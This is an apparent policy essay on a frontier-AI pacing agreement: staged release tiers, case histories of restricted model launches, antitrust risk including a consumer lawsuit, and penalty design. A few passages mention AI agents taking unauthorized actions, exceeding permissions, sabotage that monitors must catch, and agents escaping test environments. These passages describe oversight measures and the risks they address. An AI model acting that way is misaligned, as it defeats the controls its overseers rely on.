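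The outside body could keep half of the tasks secret and replace them after each round. If a model passes 80 of 100 public tasks but only 55 of 100 secret ones of the same difficulty, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, and evaluators could check whether the public tasks were in the training data. The evidence that secret tasks would help is indirect. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests each covered situations that the other company's usual tests did not. OpenAI said that Anthropic's unfamiliar scenarios, such as those on whistleblowing, were useful for checking whether OpenAI's models also behaved well outside its own benchmarks.

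## Setting the stages of a model's release

Once tests show what a model can do, the agreement has to settle who may use it and when. Companies already stage their releases, but each has its own stages and its own reasons for moving between them. Two companies can only apply the same rule if they share a set of release tiers, which are stages of access with defined users and safeguards. Six tiers cover current practice:

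1. Under study: the model is finished, but only the people testing it may use it.
2. Internal deployment: employees and automated agents use it in the company's own work.
3. Named outside testers: government institutes and independent red-teamers use it.
4. Vetted customers: organisations that the company has checked use it, sometimes with fewer restrictions than the public would have.
5. General public: anyone can use it through an app or an API.
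6. Published weights: anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines.

Each step gives more people access and makes it harder for the company to change its mind.

### Why internal deployment is a tier

If the worry is AI building AI, a model's most important user is the company that made it, even though people usually call a model released only once customers can use it. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on an unreleased model called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, and Anthropic had no plans to release it. If the tiers began with outside testers, none of them would have applied to Model 2, even though the code and data it produced could have gone into every later Claude model.

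The attack on Hugging Face raises the same problem. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI described one of the two models involved as an "internal-only research prototype" that it had never meant to release. OpenAI then deactivated the prototype, encrypted it, and restricted researchers' access to it. So a company can reverse internal deployment when it wants to.

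Anthropic has begun to treat internal use as a separate stage of release. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company delayed "full internal deployment of a frontier model" while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. The statement doesn't specify which model this was or what staff could still do with it, so a rival couldn't check it.

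A contract needs to define clearly when internal deployment starts, or a company could describe months of heavy use as a trial. A sensible starting point is the first time anyone uses the model for work other than testing the model itself. Capability research would stay off limits until the waiting period ended.

### Why a company can't take back published weights

A company can switch off a model it hosts, but once it publishes the weights, other people have copies it can't delete. It also can't see how people use those copies or make them install a fix, and anyone with enough skill can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards.

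Testers should retrain the model to remove its safeguards before they judge whether the company may publish it. Publication should also have the strictest standard of any step, because a mistake is permanent.

A developer may argue that releasing its weights adds no danger when people can already download a similar model. This is reasonable if the two models are equal. But if "similar" includes "slightly better", a series of developers could each go slightly beyond the last. A fixed danger threshold avoids this gradual increase.

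### How companies have staged releases

OpenAI set an early example of staged release with GPT-2, a text generator it announced in February 2019. Worried about misuse, it published only a small version at first, then larger ones, and the full model in November. According to The Decoder, Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that this was useful because others could easily replicate the work, but thought it might set a precedent.

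In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to vetted customers, having found it unusually good at discovering and exploiting software flaws. These customers were members of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page model card for the model, the first time it had published a card without offering the model for sale. *Project Glasswing*, an online summary of the system card, explains that Anthropic used classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) to monitor these partners for misuse, but not to block it.

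Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article, says that a group on the chat service Discord got into the model on the first day of its restricted release. If that is right, the list of approved customers did not show everyone who had access.

On 9 June Anthropic released one model under two names, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. Fable 5 has classifiers that can stop the main model from answering. Anthropic said these safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions, including some harmless ones. An entry test for public release needs to measure how many attacks the safeguards miss, which this figure does not show. A thief who stole Fable 5's weights would also have Mythos 5, so both versions need the same security.

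Users couldn't always tell when the safeguards applied. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Anthropic at first obscured this, then apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

Three days after the release, the White House banned foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic cut off all users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Yet The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) cites people close to the matter as saying that government agencies had tested Fable 5 and approved it for launch only days before its release. Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had shared some findings with it, and Amazon's chief executive spoke to officials on the day of the order. The suspension lasted several weeks.

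Officials then decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities. Nolan reports that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout and split the model into restricted tiers. The administration acted with few rules and little transparency, so other developers couldn't have predicted how it would treat their own models.

An executive order from early June had set up a more orderly but voluntary procedure. The Internet Governance Project (2026) explains that agencies would develop a classified benchmark to decide which models the order covers. Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for companies to train for it, but also prevents them from checking that the government treats everyone alike.

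OpenAI restricted some functions of GPT-6 Astra more than the model as a whole. It had said in August that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. In *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it announced that a limited set of organisations would get access first, followed by paying ChatGPT users over the following days. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests.

Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on 30 September. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models that Google has rolled out since mid-October. If Argon was one of them, its restricted stage may have lasted only about two weeks.

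| Release | Who decided | Evidence | Length of the restriction | What outsiders could confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | Its own concerns about misuse | About nine months | Which versions they could download |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Its own tests | About two months, until Mythos 5 replaced it | The main partners, but not how they used it |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic, then the White House | Tests of the safeguards; the government's evidence is unclear | None at first, then several weeks of suspension | Whether they had access, but not always when safeguards applied |
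| Mythos 5 | Anthropic, then the White House | The same underlying model | Still vetted customers only in its successors | That the public couldn't buy it |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, under government pressure | Officials' view of its capabilities | Unclear | The delay, but not the reasons |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Its own assessment of cyber risk | Days for most functions; no end date for advanced cyber functions | That the public version refuses some requests |
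| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Unclear | Possibly about two weeks | The restricted start |

In every case, either the company or the government made the decision, and outsiders saw what was decided much more clearly than the evidence behind it. None of these releases followed a schedule that two companies shared.

### Whether Anthropic stopped releasing models in November

Anthropic said it had put general releases on hold, but several reports confused this with two other decisions. The six-week delay applied to training a model that Anthropic had not begun pretraining, so there was nothing yet to release or use. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, presents the delay as a pause in the next model's release. Johnson writes that it applied to a model's public release and its use by employees.

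Amodei described three separate steps. Anthropic delayed pretraining, limited the internal use of one finished model, and "recently paused the general release of new frontier models". The pause has no fixed end date, and releases are to resume when the company's misuse classifiers meet the standard it believes more capable models require.

Reuters and CNN both based their reports of the hold on Amodei's essay. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says the hold covers only some frontier models. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so the hold either began less than three weeks before the essay or didn't cover that release. Fable 5.1 had come out ten weeks before Fable 5.2, so an outsider wouldn't yet find a gap of a few weeks unusual. The hold is probably real, but the release record won't provide much evidence about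 it until early 2027.

### What a release delay slows down

A release delay alone doesn't stop a company from training its next model or using the current one to help. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as slowing some releases and pausing some training, "but neither is stopping".

The Mythos delay is a rough test of whether delaying a release slows progress inside the company. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei said that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 and made them generally available only in June. All four months fall within the period of faster progress that METR measured at Anthropic. Nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have moved if it had released the models in February, but the delay didn't prevent rapid internal progress.

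Delaying a release could speed up research a little, since chips that aren't serving customers can run experiments, but it also reduces revenue, which pays for chips. Amodei thinks that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The lead it gave up was mainly in what it could sell, because it still had the models. The AI analyst ChrisGPT argued to Axios in August that if other companies slowed down and Anthropic didn't pause internally, Anthropic would most likely reach human-level AI first.

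Holding a model back from public release keeps it from AI researchers outside the company, including rivals who might use it to build their own models. It may also reduce the pressure on those rivals to release something quickly, though Google's four releases since mid-October suggest this effect is weak. Under a pacing agreement, a delay in public release should count as slowing down only if the company also limits internal use.

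### How much time staging buys for defenders

The better argument for staging is that defenders can fix software before attackers get an equally capable model. This is urgent because, according to The Hacker News (2026), Mythos-class models can turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack in hours or even minutes, when it used to take weeks. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in one test, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows.

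Project Glasswing began in April. In early October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, nearly matched Mythos at writing exploits. If that assessment is right, defenders had a head start of about six months. They would not have had it if Anthropic had given everyone Mythos Preview without safeguards in April. This benefit didn't require Anthropic to slow down its research.

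It is harder to show how well defenders used the time. Mathur reports that Amodei claimed the number of security issues Anthropic fixed in its own systems was typical of what AI was finding across the industry. That suggests there is a lot to fix, but the number doesn't separate serious flaws from trivial ones. Cybersecurity customers were frustrated during the June suspension, which is some evidence that they found the models useful.

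The stage also has to last long enough for fixes to reach users. Suppose a software maker takes 30 days to write a fix and users take another 30 to install it. A 90-day stage for vetted customers would then protect users only from flaws that these partners find in the first 30 days. With the same figures, the two months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 would have been long enough only for flaws found in the first few days. Much therefore depended on Fable 5's classifiers, which kept the public from using the model's most dangerous abilities while flaws were still being fixed.

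### Who gets early access

Vetted access tends to favour large customers. Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners for Glasswing, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia. The main exception was the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. 9to5Mac (2026) reports that Anthropic expanded the programme in June to around 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, reportedly including Samsung and NATO.

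Starting with large firms makes sense because a fix to Windows or a widely used cloud service protects many people who never had access to the model. But a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a popular piece of code may need the model's help more. Each new organisation also had to satisfy Anthropic's security requirements, which are easier for a company with a big security team to meet. Dropping those requirements would make leaks more likely.

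A developer could scan a small organisation's software and send the organisation the results, so that it never needs access to the model. The agreement should also require companies to publish their admission criteria and reserve some places for maintainers of widely used software, whatever their size. An outside body could hear appeals from rejected applicants.

Several Glasswing partners also develop AI models. A signatory that gets early access to a rival's model as a vetted customer should therefore have to respect the waiting period too, and use the model only for the security work that justified its access.

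### A tier table for two companies

The table below, like the waiting period, applies to any model that beats its developer's previous best. The clock starts when the company registers the finished model with the outside body. Minor updates wouldn't have to go through every stage. The periods are suggestions. A model above the danger threshold could reach the public after 150 days at the earliest, about a month longer than Anthropic held back its Mythos-class models. A less dangerous model could skip the stage for vetted customers and reach the public after 60 days.

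If the condition in the last column occurs, the company must move the model back to the previous tier within 24 hours and may dispute the decision only afterwards. It can keep serving customers whom the problem doesn't affect. Under this rule, defenders would have kept their access in June. To move up again, the model must pass a new version of the entry test with a higher pass mark.

| Tier | Entry test | Minimum time before the next tier | Safeguards | Evidence kept | Who approves | When to move back |
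|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under study | None; the company registers the model | 14 days | Isolated machines; access for testers only | Hash of the weights; access log | The company | Testing becomes unsafe; the company encrypts the model and stops |
| Internal deployment | Tests for dangerous abilities; monitors catch planted sabotage | 16 days; no capability research before day 60 | Agents can't change training code or their own monitoring | Log of every job and where its output went | Embedded evaluators | An agent seriously exceeds its permissions, or monitoring fails |
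| Named outside testers | Review of security for the weights | 30 days | Named accounts; no training on the model's answers | All test reports, including unfavourable ones | Embedded evaluators | Someone else gains access |
| Vetted customers | Outside testers' results; security checks on each customer | 90 days above the danger threshold; optional below it | Monitoring; access only to functions the customer needs | Customer list; refusals; misuse reports | The outside body | A customer misuses the model or lets others in |
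| General public | Safeguards withstand an agreed number of attacks | 180 days | Classifiers block dangerous requests and notify the user | Share of attacks missed; changes to classifiers | The outside body | Someone finds a repeatable way past the safeguards that the company can't close in three days |
| Published weights | Model stays below the danger threshold after testers retrain it to remove its safeguards | Not applicable | None that the company can enforce | Test results; hash of the published file | The outside body, unanimously | Impossible |

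## Keeping the agreement within competition law

If two companies agreed to terms like those in the table above, each would be promising its main rival to keep a finished model off the market for months. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade", and agreeing to produce less is one of the oldest ways to restrain trade. A pacing agreement limits how fast models improve, not how many subscriptions a company sells, but customers could still complain that they got less than competition would have given them.

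The payoffs that lead AI companies to race have the same structure as those in an ordinary cartel. Two oil companies earn more if both cut production than if both pump at full speed, but each is tempted to cheat. AI companies would argue that they gain from a lower risk of disaster, not from higher prices. That may be true, but American courts have been reluctant to accept such arguments.

### What courts condemn outright and what they weigh

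Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever the justification. The law firm Holland & Knight lists price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up markets and restricting output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition, and the defendants must then show that it also benefits competition. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a milder restriction would have achieved the same benefits.

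Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a formal pausing agreement as a "naked" output restriction, one whose only purpose is to limit supply, and condemn it per se. He cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, in which the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn output limits this way. But the Court applied the rule of reason in that case, because teams in a sports league have to agree on some things to have anything to sell, and it still ruled against the NCAA.

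Safety is a poor defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had decided in favour of competition and an industry could not decide for itself that competition was too dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from the companies. No court has said so, and a drafter shouldn't count on it.

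The companies would do better to claim benefits that competition law recognises. For example, customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, so a common test helps companies compete on safety. This is a good argument for tests and standards, but it does little to justify limiting how fast companies develop AI.

Companies can also argue that a restriction is ancillary, meaning that it is part of a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary for it. Courts judge ancillary restrictions under the rule of reason. Suppose two companies test each other's models and promise not to train on the answers. Neither would give the other access without that promise, so it is ancillary. A promise not to release each model during a 30-day test is harder to defend, since OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 after releasing them. The companies would have to show that their test works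 only before release. A cap on capability supports no separate project, because its purpose is to slow development.

### Which terms carry the most risk

No court has ruled on any of the terms below, so the ranking is a judgment based on older cases.

| Term | Risk | What raises it | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Low | Adding launch dates, costs or training plans | Sharing only technical details |
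| Common safety standards | Low to moderate | Shutting out small rivals; stopping anyone from being safer | Open participation; freedom to exceed the standard |
| Joint testing | Low to moderate | Showing rivals each other's unreleased models | Using an outside tester |
| Common release criteria | Moderate to high | A duty to withhold any model that fails | Each company decides what to do about its result |
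| Shared waiting period | High | A fixed period with penalties between companies | Each company sets its own, or a law sets one |
| Agreed limit on capability | Highest | Companies choose the limit and cover most of the market | A law sets it |

The most important fact is whether each company remains free to decide whether to release a model. If an outside body reports that a model failed a test for biological weapons, and the developer then chooses to withhold it, the test is much like a product rating. If the developers have promised each other to withhold any model that fails, they have restricted output. Unfortunately, only the second arrangement works as a pacing agreement. Felstead points out that the commitments, notices to rivals, verification and penalties that make a pause effective are also what a plaintiff would use to prove that an agreement exists.

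An agreement could also shut out rivals. *The "Safety" Cartel* (aicentral) argues that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when its rivals' models can pass. Companies in other industries have used safety standards against competitors. In the 1980s, makers of steel conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting to keep plastic conduit out of the electrical code, and the Supreme Court refused them antitrust immunity. David Sacks, now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, makes a similar complaint about Amodei's November plan, calling its requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Applying a standard only to models at the frontier would address much of this concern.

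The agreement's market coverage is harder to fix. A pacing agreement works best when every frontier developer signs, but customers then have no frontier developer outside the agreement to buy from. According to aicentral, the International Center for Law & Economics suggested that the government protect research collaborations below a 25% market share. If five developers were equally large, any two of them would exceed that limit, with a combined 40%.

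### What rivals may tell each other

Courts usually judge an exchange of information under the rule of reason, but they can also treat it as evidence of a secret agreement. The best official guide for AI companies is a 2014 statement on cybersecurity by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two agencies that enforce federal antitrust law. They considered well-designed sharing of technical threat information unlikely to raise concerns. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, this covers information such as attack signatures and defenses, but not prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans. Reports of AI incidents and model vulnerabilities resemble the technical information it covers, while capabilities, training investment and release dates are much closer to the business information it excludes.

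Verification requires a lot of the information that competitors are forbidden to share, such as training plans and lists of unreleased models. Under the access clause suggested earlier, evaluators see this information and rivals receive only a verdict on each commitment. The agreement should also bar the evaluators and the outside body from passing the information on.

Even a pass or fail verdict can let rivals infer that a release is coming if it is published the day after a company finishes a model. The outside body could instead publish all verdicts together on a fixed day each month. It would still have to warn the other companies immediately about an urgent danger, such as a new way for agents to escape from a test environment, but it could describe the danger without naming the model or its release date. Safety staff at each company should receive these warnings, not the people who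 set prices and plan launches.

### How carmakers' technical meetings became a cartel

BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group held regular technical meetings about AdBlue, a liquid their diesel cars needed to remove nitrogen oxides from exhaust gas. They had a legitimate reason to meet, but between 2009 and 2014 they also agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should go between refills, and reached a common understanding of how much AdBlue a car should use. According to the European Commission, they could have cleaned the exhaust better than the law required, but avoided competing to do so.

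In July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The companies had restricted technical development rather than fixing prices or dividing up customers. EU competition law explicitly prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit technical development.

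The Commission accepted some of the companies' other cooperation. They could standardise the opening for filling the tank, discuss quality standards for AdBlue and jointly develop software for dosing it. These projects helped each company build the technology without limiting how well any of them used it.

The carmakers' agreement kept pollution higher than it could have been, whereas a pacing agreement is meant to make AI safer. An EU regulator could take this into account, since EU law allows some restrictive agreements if they are indispensable for benefits that consumers share and leave enough competition. But a waiting period or a cap on capability limits technical development directly. A common safety standard could also repeat the carmakers' mistake if it defined how much safety was enough. It should set a minimum and leave every company free to compete to exceed it.

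### Buist v. Anthropic

Consumers have already sued over pacing, although no contract exists. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to AI services filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The defendants are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). The plaintiffs are from Florida and California (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*) and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

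*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a case built on public statements and press reports, without leaked emails or inside witnesses. The plaintiffs allege that Amodei's essay was an offer and that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind accepted it the same day, Musk with a post that read "Dario is right". They also cite a working group that they say has met since July, and OpenAI's statement that it had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. They argue that Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver proves the companies knew they were coordinating.

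The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes them calling Amodei's plan a shortcut that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". After the engineers' case, they need only show that the companies agreed to compete less because of the danger.

Subscription prices haven't risen, so the plaintiffs say they suffered a "quality-adjusted overcharge". Levine (2026) explains in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that customers pay partly for ongoing improvements, so the same monthly fee buys less if the companies agree to slow them. Suppose 10 million people pay $20 a month and a jury decides that slower progress made each subscription worth $2 less a month. The loss is $240 million a year, which becomes $720 million because the Clayton Act entitles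 private antitrust plaintiffs to triple damages. A single defendant could have to pay all of it.

The case has serious weaknesses. Agreeing with an essay isn't the same as agreeing to do what it proposes, and the only step Altman clearly accepted in September was to admit outside evaluators, which restricts nobody's output. Companies also have a right to ask the government for laws that would reduce competition. The plaintiffs concede that the slowdown hasn't yet affected any product. They would also have to prove how fast the models would have improved without the alleged agreement, and METR's finding that Anthropic has been speeding up doesn't help them. Anthropic's later decision to delay its next training run is a better example of slowing, but the delay did not depend on what its rivals did.

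A court can infer an agreement from conduct if each company knew of a joint plan and then took part in it. A signed pacing agreement would remove the plaintiffs' biggest problem, which is proving that the companies agreed.

The companies' responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the first case conference is set for 23 December. As of early December, there are no public reports of a ruling or class certification.

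### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei asked in September for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By 7 October, AI companies had reportedly approached Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). A waiver for conversations would let companies discuss incidents, but it's not clear that it would let them agree on a 60-day waiting period.

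FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson distrusts companies' requests for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said in September. As Mondaq explains it, he worries that established companies would get rules that keep newcomers out and permission to compete less among themselves. Lina Khan, his predecessor, argued that existing law already covers dangerous and defective products, so companies don't need a special exemption to make their products safe. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption request a ruse.

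The Justice Department has been more welcoming. In April its acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, told Semafor that he was open to "creative solutions" but would still crack down on unlawful collaboration (*DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). In September Stanley Woodward, who now heads the antitrust division, said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". He thought the existing framework could accommodate coordination on safety. The department was reportedly considering new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that companies don't need an exemption for legitimate security work because the law doesn't prohibit it.

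The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected expert opinions in November. Most contributors opposed an antitrust exemption, partly because industries have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards, but many wanted official guidance. One objected that regulators have neither the expertise nor clear legal authority to weigh lost competition against safety. Miller thinks companies have more room to cooperate under current law than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

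Felstead thinks the uncertainty does harm even if the companies would eventually win. A company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and state attorneys general who don't have to follow federal policy. Felstead's longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), argues that the mere possibility of a lawsuit can deter useful cooperation. *Buist* makes this fear more reasonable, since the plaintiffs sued over a few posts and an essay.

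These positions conflict less than they seem to. Officials who say that present law is good enough are mostly talking about threat information, standards and tests, which are at the top of the risk table. None of them has said that rivals may agree to limit how fast they develop AI. The companies do have a legal problem with the terms at the bottom of the table, but a broad exemption would be a dangerous way to solve it. Such an exemption would protect an agreement among the leading companies to compete less, even if nobody checked that the agreement made AI safer.

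### Routes to legal protection

| Route | Protection | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department says it doesn't plan to sue | Customers and states still can |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule of reason; no triple damages | Doesn't cover limits on members' other research |
| Exemption by statute | Whatever Congress grants | State law, unless Congress overrides it |
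| Limit set by a law or binding order | Very strong | Covers only what the government requires |
| Separate commitments to one outside body | Makes an agreement between rivals harder to prove | A court may infer one anyway |

To get a **business review letter**, companies describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department, which states whether it currently intends to challenge the agreement. The department can change its mind. A favourable letter might persuade a court, but it wouldn't stop a case like *Buist*. A letter would be most useful for joint testing and incident reports, where the companies have strong legal arguments and mainly want reassurance. General guidance would help too. In February 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC asked for comments on replacing the guidelines for collaborations between competitors that they had withdrawn in December 2024. There is no sign yet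 of a replacement, or of a letter about pacing.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. Members that notify the agencies within 90 days are also liable only for actual damages. The act would suit a shared laboratory for safety tests, but it excludes most agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, as a waiting period or a computing cap does. Its protection for qualifying standards bodies does not extend to the companies that take part in them, so it would not cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as founders of the body they are planning. FINRA, the model for that body, has stronger protection because a federal regulator supervises it. The companies' version would reportedly lack such supervision.

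Congress could exempt certain agreements by statute, as it did in 2015 for sharing cyber threat information. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in this year's defence bill. The bill was still pending in late November. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff) describes the fight over the bill's AI provisions without mentioning an exemption, so the exemption's prospects look poor.

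A law that imposes the limit directly would give better protection, because a company that obeys the law isn't conspiring with its rivals. Amodei now wants such a law, mainly because it would bind everyone. But Tam notes in *United States* that none of the federal safety proposals has passed. Anthropic pitched a bill to lawmakers in October, and accounts of it, including CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, describe powers to block dangerous models but no limit on pace.

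A binding **government order** protects companies in the same way. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in June was not collusion, because the White House forced it. Official encouragement isn't enough. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies gained no immunity from officials who had known about their scheme and tacitly approved it, so the voluntary White House accord doesn't protect companies that agree to slow down. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defense and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. Using it for pacing would require an administration that took the danger seriously, and Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

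That leaves **separate commitments to one independent body** as the only route companies could use now for a waiting period. It resembles the mutual auditor in *Coordinated pausing*, which Felstead considers easier to defend than a contract between rivals. He still sees a risk, because one company's failed test would make the others stop. Courts can treat a set of separate contracts as a single conspiracy if each company signs on the understanding that its rivals will do the same.

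The risky clause is therefore "we will wait 60 days as long as the others do", even though that promise makes sense in a prisoner's dilemma. In a safer version, each company would choose its own waiting period, promise it to the outside body without any condition about rivals, and keep the right to withdraw on 90 days' public notice. The body would publish whether each company had kept its promise. Competitors may lawfully watch each other and respond, provided they decide separately, so a company that saw a rival stop waiting could give notice too. A plaintiff could still argue that the companies had set up the system together to slow the market. The companies would also give up the right to sue a rival that broke its promise.

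## Penalties, exit terms and companies that do not sign

If rivals can't sue over a breach, only the state or the outside body that received the promise can impose a penalty. The table compares ways to make a promise binding. In escrow, a neutral party holds money and pays it out when an agreed condition is met.

| Arrangement | Who acts on a breach | What the company loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
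| Contract with agreed damages | The other party, through a court or arbitrator | A sum fixed in advance | Courts may refuse to enforce a large sum |
| Deposit in escrow | The holder of the deposit | Money it has already handed over | Ties up capital; courts may treat it like agreed damages |
| Licence condition | The licensing authority | The right to train or sell models | So drastic that the authority may hesitate to use it |
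| Statute with fines | A regulator or attorney general | A fine up to the legal maximum | The maximum is often too low, and appeals take years |
| Power to stop training or release | A regulator | Time, and perhaps its lead | Officials could misuse it |

Companies could set up a contract or a deposit without waiting for Congress. But American courts generally enforce damages agreed in advance only if the sum is a reasonable forecast of what the other party would lose. An outside body loses very little when a company breaks its promise, so a court might well refuse to award it billions. Rivals lose more, because they hold back while the company doesn't, but payments between rivals would bring back the antitrust problem. English courts are more lenient. Since 2015 they have asked whether a sum is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in having the promise kept, so drafters should at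 least consider English law.

### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a company gains G from a breach, is caught with probability p, and pays a penalty F if caught. If it keeps the gain either way, the breach is worth G − pF on average, so the penalty deters the company only if F is greater than G/p.

If a company would gain $3 billion from a breach that has a 50% chance of being detected, the penalty must exceed $6 billion to deter it. A gain that large is plausible, since a company with $60 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 billion every 18 days.

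| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed | Share of $60 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3 billion | 5% |
| 75% | $4 billion | 7% |
| 50% | $6 billion | 10% |
| 25% | $12 billion | 20% |
| 10% | $30 billion | 50% |

Under the EU's AI Act, the largest fine for a developer of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $60 billion in annual revenue, that is $1.8 billion. If a breach would earn the company $3 billion, it would still gain $1.2 billion after paying the fine, so the fine alone would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught.

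The relevant probability is the chance that the company pays. If evaluators detect half of all breaches, a panel confirms 80% of those, and the company pays in 90% of the confirmed cases, that chance is 36% and the penalty has to exceed $8.3 billion. A deposit helps because nobody has to collect the money afterwards.

The company will also act on its own estimate of these numbers, so the true detection rate won't deter managers who think they can fool the evaluators. No fine will deter a company that expects to win the whole race by breaching the agreement, because it would gain more than it could lose in court.

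### Penalties other than money

Taking away what a company gained from a breach can do more than a fine. The outside body could make the company stop the forbidden use, restart its waiting period, and delete whatever it made with the model. In 2021, for example, the FTC made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete facial recognition algorithms it had built from users' photos without proper consent. Deletion can't undo a breach once the company has published the resulting model's weights, so the agreement should ban publishing them during an investigation.

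Signatories could also withhold part of their executives' bonuses for two years and cancel it after a deliberate breach, so that the people who decide whether to cheat would risk their own money. A listed company such as Anthropic has a further reason to be careful, because shareholders can sue over false statements about its compliance.

Penalizing a violator by cutting it off from warnings about dangerous models would be a mistake, because it would make an accident at that company more likely.

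### One breach, day by day

Suppose a company has promised to wait 60 days before using a new model for capability research, so that people can study the model first. The time limits below are suggestions.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company registers its finished model, and the 60 days begin |
| 20 | Researchers use the model to write training data for its successor |
| 35 | Evaluators find this data in the successor's training files and notify the company and the outside body; the company stops the use that day and sets the data aside |
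| 42 | The company's reply is due |
| 56 | An independent panel decides whether the company broke its promise |
| 57 | The outside body publishes the finding and applies the remedy |
| 95 | The restarted waiting period ends |

The company might reply that the data was meant for safety training and reached the successor by mistake. Under a rule about where output goes, the company's intent doesn't matter. The panel only has to establish that the data entered the training run, which the logs show.

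An honest mistake should still restart the waiting period, because the successor benefited from the breach even though it was unintentional. The company should lose money only if it was careless, acted deliberately or hid the breach. A company that reported its own honest mistake on day 21 would have to wait until day 81 but would pay nothing, which gives it a reason to come forward.

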